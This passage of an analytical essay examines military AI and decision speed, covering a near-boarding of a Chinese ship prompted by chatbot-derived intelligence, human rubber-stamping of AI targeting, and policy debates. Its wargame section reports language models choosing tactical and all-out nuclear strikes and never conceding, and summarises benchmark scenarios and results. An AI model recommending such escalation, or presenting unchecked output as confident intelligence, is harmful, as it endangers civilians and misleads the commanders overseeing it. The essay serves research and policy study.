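The Pentagon did not comment to CNN. A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats each day and does not discuss specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP's questions (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

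Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also asked whether there had been other serious failures the public did not know about. They offered no new evidence about either case.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". A boarding would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but it might not have led to fighting. In 1993, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi and American inspectors searched the ship and found none. China was furious, but no war followed. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

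The circumstances in 2026 were more dangerous in one respect, because American forces were fighting a war in the same region and preparing an armed boarding. The crew might have resisted, or Beijing might have retaliated. If either had happened, the escalation would have begun with a boarding that American commanders ordered deliberately because of a false report. Stricter control over weapons would not have prevented it, since nobody would have fired by mistake.

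### What the extra time made possible

No public account gives the number of hours between the analyst's question and the cancelled boarding. AI shortened the analysis and the writing of the report, but commanders still had to read it, plan an interception, launch aircraft and prepare a boarding team. Those steps could not be done in seconds, because their speed depended on people, ships and aircraft.

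That slower part gave officials a chance to find the error. For illustration, if the boarding had been due 12 hours after the report and officials had started a three-hour check at the eighth hour, they would have found the error an hour before the boarding. If faster planning had moved the boarding up to the tenth hour, the same check would have finished an hour too late.

A slow decision cycle gives people time to check a claim but does not ensure that they do. The extra time helped with the false report only because somebody used it to examine the evidence. Until then, the mistake had become more serious over time as more people read the report and acted on it. At Minab, officials had far longer and still missed the error.

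The two operations also differed in how late commanders could change their minds. They could call back the aircraft at any point before the boarding, and even a boarding team can stop and leave, but a cruise missile strike on a school cannot be undone.

### Why human approval is not enough

People approved both the strikes in Iran and the preparations to intercept the Chinese ship, so critics argue that keeping a human in the loop does not by itself prevent mistakes. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough as AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

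Even with enough time, a commander who relies on the same faulty record as the software will often make the same mistake. Adding approvers helps little if they all rely on that record. Similarly, in 1980, several screens repeated a single fault in the nuclear warning system. In the ship case, commanders received a report that looked like any other and may have had no reason to suspect that its main claim came from a chatbot.

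Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while knowing less about its sources. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers have found a similar habit in ordinary chatbot users, who check answers less and less and sometimes accept ones they know to be wrong.

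There is evidence of the same habit in Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected members of Hamas, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that rate, a list of 1,000 suspects would include 100 misidentified people. If reviewers caught a quarter of those mistakes, they would still approve the other 75.

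Shanahan said that strong pressure to find more targets could produce the same rubber-stamping in American operations. McAuliffe added that faster dynamic targeting makes it harder to be certain who a target is and who else a strike might harm.

An ordinary chatbot also does not look like a weapon, so an analyst may use it without the checks that apply to a targeting system. The Pentagon wants to give AI tools to all three million of its military and civilian personnel, and with that many users even a small error rate could matter. If 1% of them asked one important question a day, and one answer in 10,000 contained a serious error that the user missed, there would be three such errors every day. These rates are invented for illustration. CNN's sources said that different parts of the military use different tools and have no common standard for checking their output.

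Human approval was still valuable in the ship case because officials had the authority to stop the operation and did so, but they checked the intelligence only late in the process. A label stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted questions before any aircraft took off. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese AI analyst, who recommends the traditional practice of comparing several sources. As with nuclear warnings, this helps only if the sources are independent.

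### The military case for faster targeting

Supporters of rapid targeting argue that deciding slowly often means missing the target. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may fire and leave before headquarters approves an attack. Klare reports that American officials valued Maven because it helped them destroy Iran's forces quickly and keep them from rebuilding. If fewer missiles reached American bases or Gulf cities as a result, faster targeting saved lives, but nobody has published a count that would show whether it prevented more deaths than it caused.

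Armies also collect more information than people can review. Feldstein said that Israel had gathered about a million phone calls a day. Without software, analysts would have to ignore most of it, and might miss evidence that a building was a school as easily as evidence that it was a headquarters.

Officials also worry about falling behind China. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, citing CNN, summarises their argument that the United States might one day have to fight an opponent who could stay ahead of it. In such a war, a navy that took hours to find an enemy ship could lose its own ships first.

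This argument for speed is strong against an enemy who is about to fire, but much weaker for deciding to board a cargo ship while at peace with China. A missile launcher may disappear within ten minutes, but a navy can follow a cargo ship for days while analysts check what it is carrying.

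## Wargames and simulated crises

A wargame can isolate the effect of decision speed because its organisers can replay one crisis and change only that condition. Comparing the Minab strike with the false report about the Chinese ship does not isolate it, because the two cases differed in weapons, evidence and opponents as well as speed. So far, researchers have mostly changed conditions other than speed, such as a weapon's accuracy or the AI model that makes the decisions, so they have learned more about the judgement of AI than about what happens when decisions get faster.

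### RAND's war between "thinking machines"

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea have all deployed AI and uncrewed weapons in large numbers. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the main events:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. This has little effect, because the carrier is not very modern.
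2. American and Japanese forces hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China just watches.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans are baffled, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine warfare, which sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The allies send anti-submarine forces. China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
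6. China launches a large missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffer damage and casualties despite their defences. The fleets withdraw and China declares victory.

The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

The researchers sorted each side's forces by whether people or machines mainly made the decisions and whether people or machines were mainly on the battlefield. They thought escalation was least likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can hold back and losing a machine gives them less reason to retaliate. The American and Japanese forces were mostly of this kind. China's forces were closer to the opposite, more dangerous mix, in which machines decide and people fight. China's AI chose moves that the Americans could not interpret, and its submarine had a crew whose deaths China felt forced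 to avenge. But the safer mix left the allies reacting to China, which largely decided when the conflict would escalate.

RAND's study also sorts systems in a grid, by decision speed and motion. This grid is closer than Sacks's to the grid of speed and mobility, but "at rest" means software with no physical body, not a weapon that stays in one place. A ship's missile defences therefore count as "in motion". The foundation's article concludes that faster systems generally pose higher risks, with some exceptions. An automatic cyber counterattack could cause serious escalation even though nothing moves, while a fast air defence with a human supervisor may be fairly safe.

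According to RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The events described in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article give this only limited support. The fastest weapons were the automatic missile defences, and China did not react to them. The article instead attributes the escalation to machine behaviour that the other side could not understand and to the low psychological barrier to attacking something without a crew. The Americans would probably have been just as confused by the one-ship blockade if Laoshi had taken a week to recommend it.

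RAND's researchers call their work exploratory and recommend more wargames. A single game cannot show whether slower machines would have led to a different result, and other players might have made other choices. RAND also reports that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see replacing crewed forces as a weaker commitment. The second finding goes against Leys's concern that South Korea would lose confidence if robots replaced American soldiers, but it calls for the same caution, because players with no real country to defend may be easier to reassure.

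### The first language-model wargames

Researchers began using large language models, the software behind chatbots, as a cheap substitute for human players. Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work. Developers have since replaced the models tested in those studies, so the numerical results are now mainly of historical interest.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three situations: one with no initial conflict, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

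They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with non-violent escalation at 12 and violence at 28. They then added up each country's points for the turn. The table gives the results when the simulation began without a conflict.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average score per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
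| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4 Base was unusual because OpenAI had not yet trained it to follow instructions or avoid harm. It once produced "We have it! Let's use it" as the justification for a nuclear attack.

Average escalation scores can mislead because they can hide a rare nuclear strike, which matters more than the average to a government choosing an adviser. Llama 2 Chat had the lowest score, partly because it took fewer actions overall, but it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high without attacking anyone.

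None of the models de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns, and escalation sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn. Rivera and colleagues' study had no human players, but they note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. They suggest, though nobody had tested this, that the models may have learned from academic writing that focuses more on how countries escalate than on how they de-escalate.

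In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis near Taiwan. An American aircraft carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels, and each team advises the president on whether to use a new AI weapon. The president uses the weapon whatever the team recommends, and it misfires and kills Chinese militia members. The team then has to plan a response to this accidental escalation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o went through the same crisis, each simulating whole teams of experts and their discussions.

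Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models were less like the experts by this measure. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire on the Chinese vessels, and even more so when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

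The simulated discussions were poor. Players seldom disagreed, and describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change what the team did. Real teams' choices depend heavily on who their members are, so models that don't reflect this cannot replace them.

The researchers told some teams of experts that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no significant effect on their decisions. People who supervise a weapon need to take its error rate into account, and these experts apparently did not, even though no attack was seconds away.

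Lamparth and colleagues varied the length of the simulated discussion from none to about 1,050 words per move. With more discussion, the models took more actions overall and chose more aggressive ones, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggressiveness. Longer deliberation therefore does not necessarily lead to more restraint. This is only indirect evidence about decision speed, because writing more dialogue does not reduce a model's time pressure the way an extra hour does for a person.

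### Payne's nuclear crises

Newer models can play much longer games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

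At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for battlefield use) in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing.

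Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made opponents back down. They de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up.

These rates should not be read as forecasts. Payne had no human teams play the same game for comparison. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that chose the more forceful action, so a cautious player was likely to lose ground steadily. Payne stresses that 21 games are too few to be confident about every pattern. Newer models have since replaced these three, as Payne expected.

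### What the deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. On the escalation scale, where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines.

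In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, with the deadline approaching, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the strikes into an all-out nuclear attack. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons because it had so often failed to carry out its threats.

Against other models, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all three games without nuclear use would be open-ended would be only about 2%. But the other models did not change in the same way. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both groups, although its win rate fell from 100% to 33%.

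A bigger problem than chance is that the deadlines came with different stories, such as a government fighting for survival or a country fearing a first strike, which could have encouraged escalation by themselves. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across stories to make the deadline the likelier cause.

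Even if the deadlines were responsible, they did not force faster decisions. A model had as long to think on turn 19 of a game with a deadline as on turn 19 of an open-ended one, but with a deadline, a losing side knew it would soon have no chance to recover. This is closer to "use or lose" pressure than to a short decision cycle. The result supports the idea that running out of time to recover can make a player reckless, and a government might face the same temptation even with days to decide.

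### How stable the models' choices are

An experiment on speed is harder to interpret if a model's answers to the same question vary for no apparent reason. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this variation with 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. They asked eight models the same questions five times, changing only the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

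In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats rather than use. Gemini recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of answers, but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A model that gives different answers to the same question is hard to rely on at any speed. A researcher who runs a simulated crisis once with a fast model and once with a slow one could also easily mistake this random variation for an effect of speed.

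Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when given added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. These sentences did not reduce the time available.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) is a better guide to testing speed. It scripts nine rounds of a worsening crisis and lets the model decide only the tenth, in which one option is a nuclear launch. Only the language changed between versions, so any difference in the model's decisions had to come from that. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. An experimenter could keep the same nine rounds and change the time limit instead.

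### People facing an AI-equipped rival

Human players respond to what they believe about the other side's AI. In early 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a crisis game with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, they randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far a rival nuclear power had adopted AI. The rival's moves followed a fixed script, from a territorial dispute to conventional strikes on early-warning radars and bomber bases.

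The two groups did not differ significantly on most measures. Players in both groups looked for diplomatic ways out and expected similar risks of nuclear escalation. But after the final attack, those who did not know about the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response. They argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate", partly to make up for what they did not know.

The researchers conclude that AI is not inherently escalatory. But with only about 15 people in each group, the game could have missed a fairly large effect, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence of safety. The game also did not test speed, since both groups faced the same attacks and could respond in the same kinds of ways.

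The players' discussions are more informative about speed. Some players in the group that knew about the rival's AI wanted to attack the part of the rival's network that supported decisions, to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. If this worked, the rival's leaders would have more time but poorer information. Other players worried that cutting communications would leave the rival's software working from outdated data and giving worse advice.

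*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports similar views from an Atlantic Council workshop. Experts ranked possible responses to a mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered a nuclear response politically unacceptable. They gave more weight to the target, damage and casualties than to whether the drones used AI. Kunertova still expects shorter timelines to make human error more likely. The workshop gathered opinions about escalation and did not put participants under time pressure.

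RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses a mathematical model to show that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by lowering its cost, as Sterbenz and Trager also found. Better chances of winning or greater political benefits could have the same effect, but the dissertation does not include faster decisions among the mechanisms. It also finds that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention.

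### What a decisive test would need

| Study | What differed between games | Did decision speed vary on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | Nothing, as there was one exploratory game | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | Model and starting situation | No, actions always took effect without delay |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Weapon accuracy, crew training, China's attitude | No, although the length of simulated discussion did |
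| CSIS | Knowledge of the rival's AI | No |
| Payne | Models, stories and deadlines | No, deadlines came with different stories |
| Jensen and colleagues | Model, country and added sentences | No |

Lin-Greenberg's drone-loss wargames also gave every team the same 30 minutes. Wargames often lack suitable comparisons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most wargames described as analytic have too few control games and do not properly assess whether their results could be due to chance.

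Turn-based games are particularly unsuited to studying decision speed because the game stops while a player thinks. A player who takes an hour to decide is at no disadvantage against one who takes a second. A test of speed needs a running clock, so that missiles keep flying and the opponent keeps acting while a team discusses what to do.

The test also has to separate the machine's speed from the time people have to review its work, because some analysts think fast software gives leaders more time and others think it gives them less. Suppose teams of officers have to decide whether to fire at a possible incoming missile that will arrive in 20 minutes. The organisers could run four versions:

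| | Team has 2 minutes to decide | Team has 10 minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes 10 seconds to assess the warning | Fast machine, rushed people | Fast machine, unhurried people |
| Software takes 5 minutes | Slow machine, rushed people | Slow machine, unhurried people |

All four versions of the test would use the same missile, sensor data, software accuracy and rules of engagement. If the rushed teams made more mistakes whatever the software's speed, the danger would come from the lack of review time. If teams made more mistakes with the faster software even when they had ten minutes, its speed would be causing mistakes in some other way, perhaps by making the answer look more certain than it was. Repeating the test with a weapon that could cross a border and with one that could not would show whether mobility changes the result.

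A wargame would need both false and real missile warnings. If every warning were false, a team that never fired would seem to have perfect judgement, even if it would also have ignored a real attack. The organisers should count how often each team fires on a false warning and how often it fails to fire on a real one. They should also record how far the fighting spreads and how long the team takes to stop it.

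The organisers could measure reliance on machine advice by having the software recommend the wrong action in, for example, 20 of every 100 cases. If rushed teams accepted 15 of those 20 and unhurried teams accepted eight, time pressure would seem to have increased their reliance. The organisers would also need teams without software, because people in a hurry make mistakes on their own. This comparison could detect the rubber-stamping that Rivera and colleagues also warn about.

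If unhurried teams fired at 10% of false alarms and rushed teams at 20%, the organisers would need roughly 200 false-alarm games at each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 48 teams, the number in Lamparth's study, the rate would have to rise from 10% to about 45% for them to detect it reliably. Language models could play thousands of games and help choose which conditions to test, but they could not replace the officers.

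A wargame that tested for a flash war would need two teams, because a scripted opponent like the one in CSIS's game cannot respond to the players. Each team would set rules for its automated weapons in advance and then try to intervene once the shooting started. The organisers would vary how quickly the weapons responded and, separately, whether each response was slightly larger or slightly smaller than the last. If the earlier model of feedback is right, faster weapons should make the fighting worse only when each response is larger than the last.

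Players in either test would also need a reason to fear waiting too long. The organisers could deduct points or prize money for every missile that got through, though this would be a poor substitute for the risk of losing a ship.

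## Rules that depend on speed and mobility

No wargame has yet isolated the effect of decision speed, but governments already have rules that depend on speed. American policy is most lenient towards automatic weapons that defend against attacks too fast for people to handle. The Red Cross wants to limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. The hardest case for any such rule is a weapon that is both fast and mobile, such as an armed drone that patrols a disputed strait and can fire within a second while a supervisor watches from shore.

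### What the Pentagon exempts from senior review

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires extra approval for some kinds of autonomous weapons but bans none. Besides going through the usual tests and legal review, these weapons need approval from a group of senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces can field them.

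Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need this senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) lists several supervised autonomous weapons that are also exempt, including those that:

- protect installations from "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle;
- defend vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board;
- defend drones and robotic vehicles on operations.

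The directive limits these exemptions to weapons that fire at objects rather than people, although a crewed aircraft presumably counts as an object.

The first exemption covers fast, fixed systems. The second covers guns such as Phalanx wherever their ship goes, so a cruiser's defences would be exempt both in its home port and a few kilometres off Iran.

The third exemption covers some systems in the fast, mobile cell. The 2012 directive exempted only the defence of staffed installations and crewed platforms, and the 2023 revision added the defence of drones. This weakens the original reason for the exemption, because hundreds of sailors may die if a ship's crew must wait for approval to fire, while a drone's owner may lose only the drone. The drone in the strait could avoid senior review if it fired only at objects that threatened it, yet it could still fire the first shot of a crisis. DefenseScoop's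 description of the exemption for drones does not require the attack to be fast or large. Permission to destroy the missile battery that fired at the drone would be harder to call defence, but the boundary is open to argument.

Little is known about how the senior review works in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet needed one. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

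The directive applies one useful limit even to exempt weapons. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. A submarine cut off from its commanders would therefore have to stop hunting when its time ran out. But the directive sets no maximum time, so a commander could let the submarine hunt for seven days or for seventy.

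The directive does not cover cyber operations, which use some of the fastest systems, or planning software such as Maven.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording is still the latest public text.

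The most disputed phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the directive leaves the phrase undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, and Just Security includes the time available among them. This is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but it also means that the standard requires the least human judgment for the fastest weapons, whether or not their owners had to make them so fast.

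Views on the rewrite differ. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried because he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. A defence official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which permits weapons that fire unless a supervisor stops them.

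Congress may settle some of this by law. A Senate committee's defence bill would make some of the directive's testing rules compulsory and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. A House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". This would bring the rules closer to the source of the mistake at Minab, where the fault was in the target data, not the missile.

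### The Red Cross limits on place, time and target

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published its own proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and any that target people. It would allow the rest under four kinds of limit:

1. They could attack only certain targets, such as objects that are military by nature.
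2. They could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale.
3. They could operate only in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present.
4. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

The limits on time and area partly make up for a lack of time for review. If nobody can check a target just before the weapon fires, somebody has to judge the situation in advance, and that judgement is more reliable if less can change in the meantime.

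In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval allows the swarm to search for them one by one. If the tanks travel at 30 kilometres an hour, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area would be about 20 square kilometres. Letting a weapon search for four times as long can therefore mean searching 16 times the area, with more chances to encounter something nobody foresaw.

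The Red Cross proposal and the American directive treat some weapons quite differently:

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Supervised gun that defends a drone against other drones | No senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Unsupervised loitering weapon that hunts radars | Senior review | Allowed only if people can supervise it, and within limits |
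| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Senior review | Banned |

The Red Cross limits would seriously constrain the drone in the strait. Its owner would have to confine it to certain waters and hours, and might have to keep it away altogether if ferries and fishing boats used the same route. But the proposal is mainly meant to protect people from unlawful or uncontrolled attacks, not to prevent escalation. A drone operating within every limit could still start a crisis by sinking an uncrewed naval vessel in an empty sea.

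### The UN talks

Governments have discussed similar limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. In 2023, the treaty's expert group recommended that states, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In September 2026, the group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

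The chair's March 2026 draft defines these weapons by human involvement rather than machine speed. It covers systems that find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". At that session, the American delegation objected to the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Other delegations thought this too weak.

The treaty's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, was supposed to decide the next step. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference ran into Saturday morning. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final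 report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to Russian and American opposition.

The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Until then, the talks are unlikely to produce a binding limit on fast, mobile weapons. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, a state building such weapons can block rules against them. The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of that treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons would probably not bind the countries whose drones are most likely to meet in a crisis.

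### The US–China statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting. The statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check whether either side complies.

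Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement. But it depends on political goodwill that a new leader may not share, and Biden left office two months after the statement.

The statement does not define human control or set a minimum time for the person's decision. A president with two minutes to accept a computer's recommendation would satisfy it. It also does not cover early-warning software, although a false alarm can mislead a leader who keeps full control of the launch. Conventional weapons are not covered either, so the drone in the strait could still attack a radar or submarine that its opponent needs for nuclear deterrence.

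American law could make the principle more durable in the United States, though it would not bind China. The Senate committee's bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a separate bill that would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate one.

### Hotlines and rules for patrols

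The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline cannot stop an exchange of fire that is over in 20 seconds, but it can help with the next decision, for example by letting one government explain that the first shot was a mistake before the other orders a larger attack.

A crisis line also depends on the other side answering. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The balloon was slow, unarmed and uncrewed, and both governments had days to think. China's refusal was a political choice, and a faster line would not have changed it.

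Rules agreed in advance still apply when the two sides can't reach each other. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, and they met regularly to discuss incidents. In 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems and proposed declaring some areas off limits to them.

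Such an agreement might require the drone in the strait to keep a minimum distance from other craft, not to aim at them, and to turn away if it cannot interpret what they are doing. Software could follow these rules more consistently than a tired crew, but it would have trouble recognising the other side's signals, especially if an opponent learned to imitate them.

A rule requiring uncrewed craft to identify themselves with a special light or radio signal could also backfire. The signal would warn others to expect a machine's reactions, but it would also show them which craft they could shoot down without killing anyone. Lin-Greenberg's research suggests that this makes an attack more tempting.

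### Required pauses

ARI proposes a "temporal minimum" under which humans would select targets by default and full autonomy would be an exception for particular missions. A required pause could also apply to interactions between machines, much like the trading halts on stock exchanges.

In the earlier model of feedback, one-second responses that each grew by 10% multiplied an exchange by 304 within a minute. If both sides must wait ten more seconds before each response, the exchange grows to only about 1.7 times its starting size in that time. If only one side waits, each pair of responses takes 12 seconds, so ten responses fit into a minute and the exchange grows to 2.6 times its starting size. One side could therefore prevent most of the growth without an agreement.

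But this holds only if the other side waits for a response before it fires again. An opponent that intends to win can use the ten seconds to keep shooting. The main objection to any pause is that the slower side may lose. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has made a broader version of this argument. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". In a speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Hegseth complained of "committee cycles measured in months and years".

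Much of that complaint concerns slow administration, which a ten-second pause in combat would not affect. The objection is also much weaker if the pause applies only to counterattacks. A ship facing the supersonic missile in the earlier example has 16 seconds for human decisions and cannot spare ten of them. But it could shoot down the missile at once and wait before attacking the battery that launched it. Likewise, a drone could dodge or intercept an attack immediately but need a person's approval to fire back.

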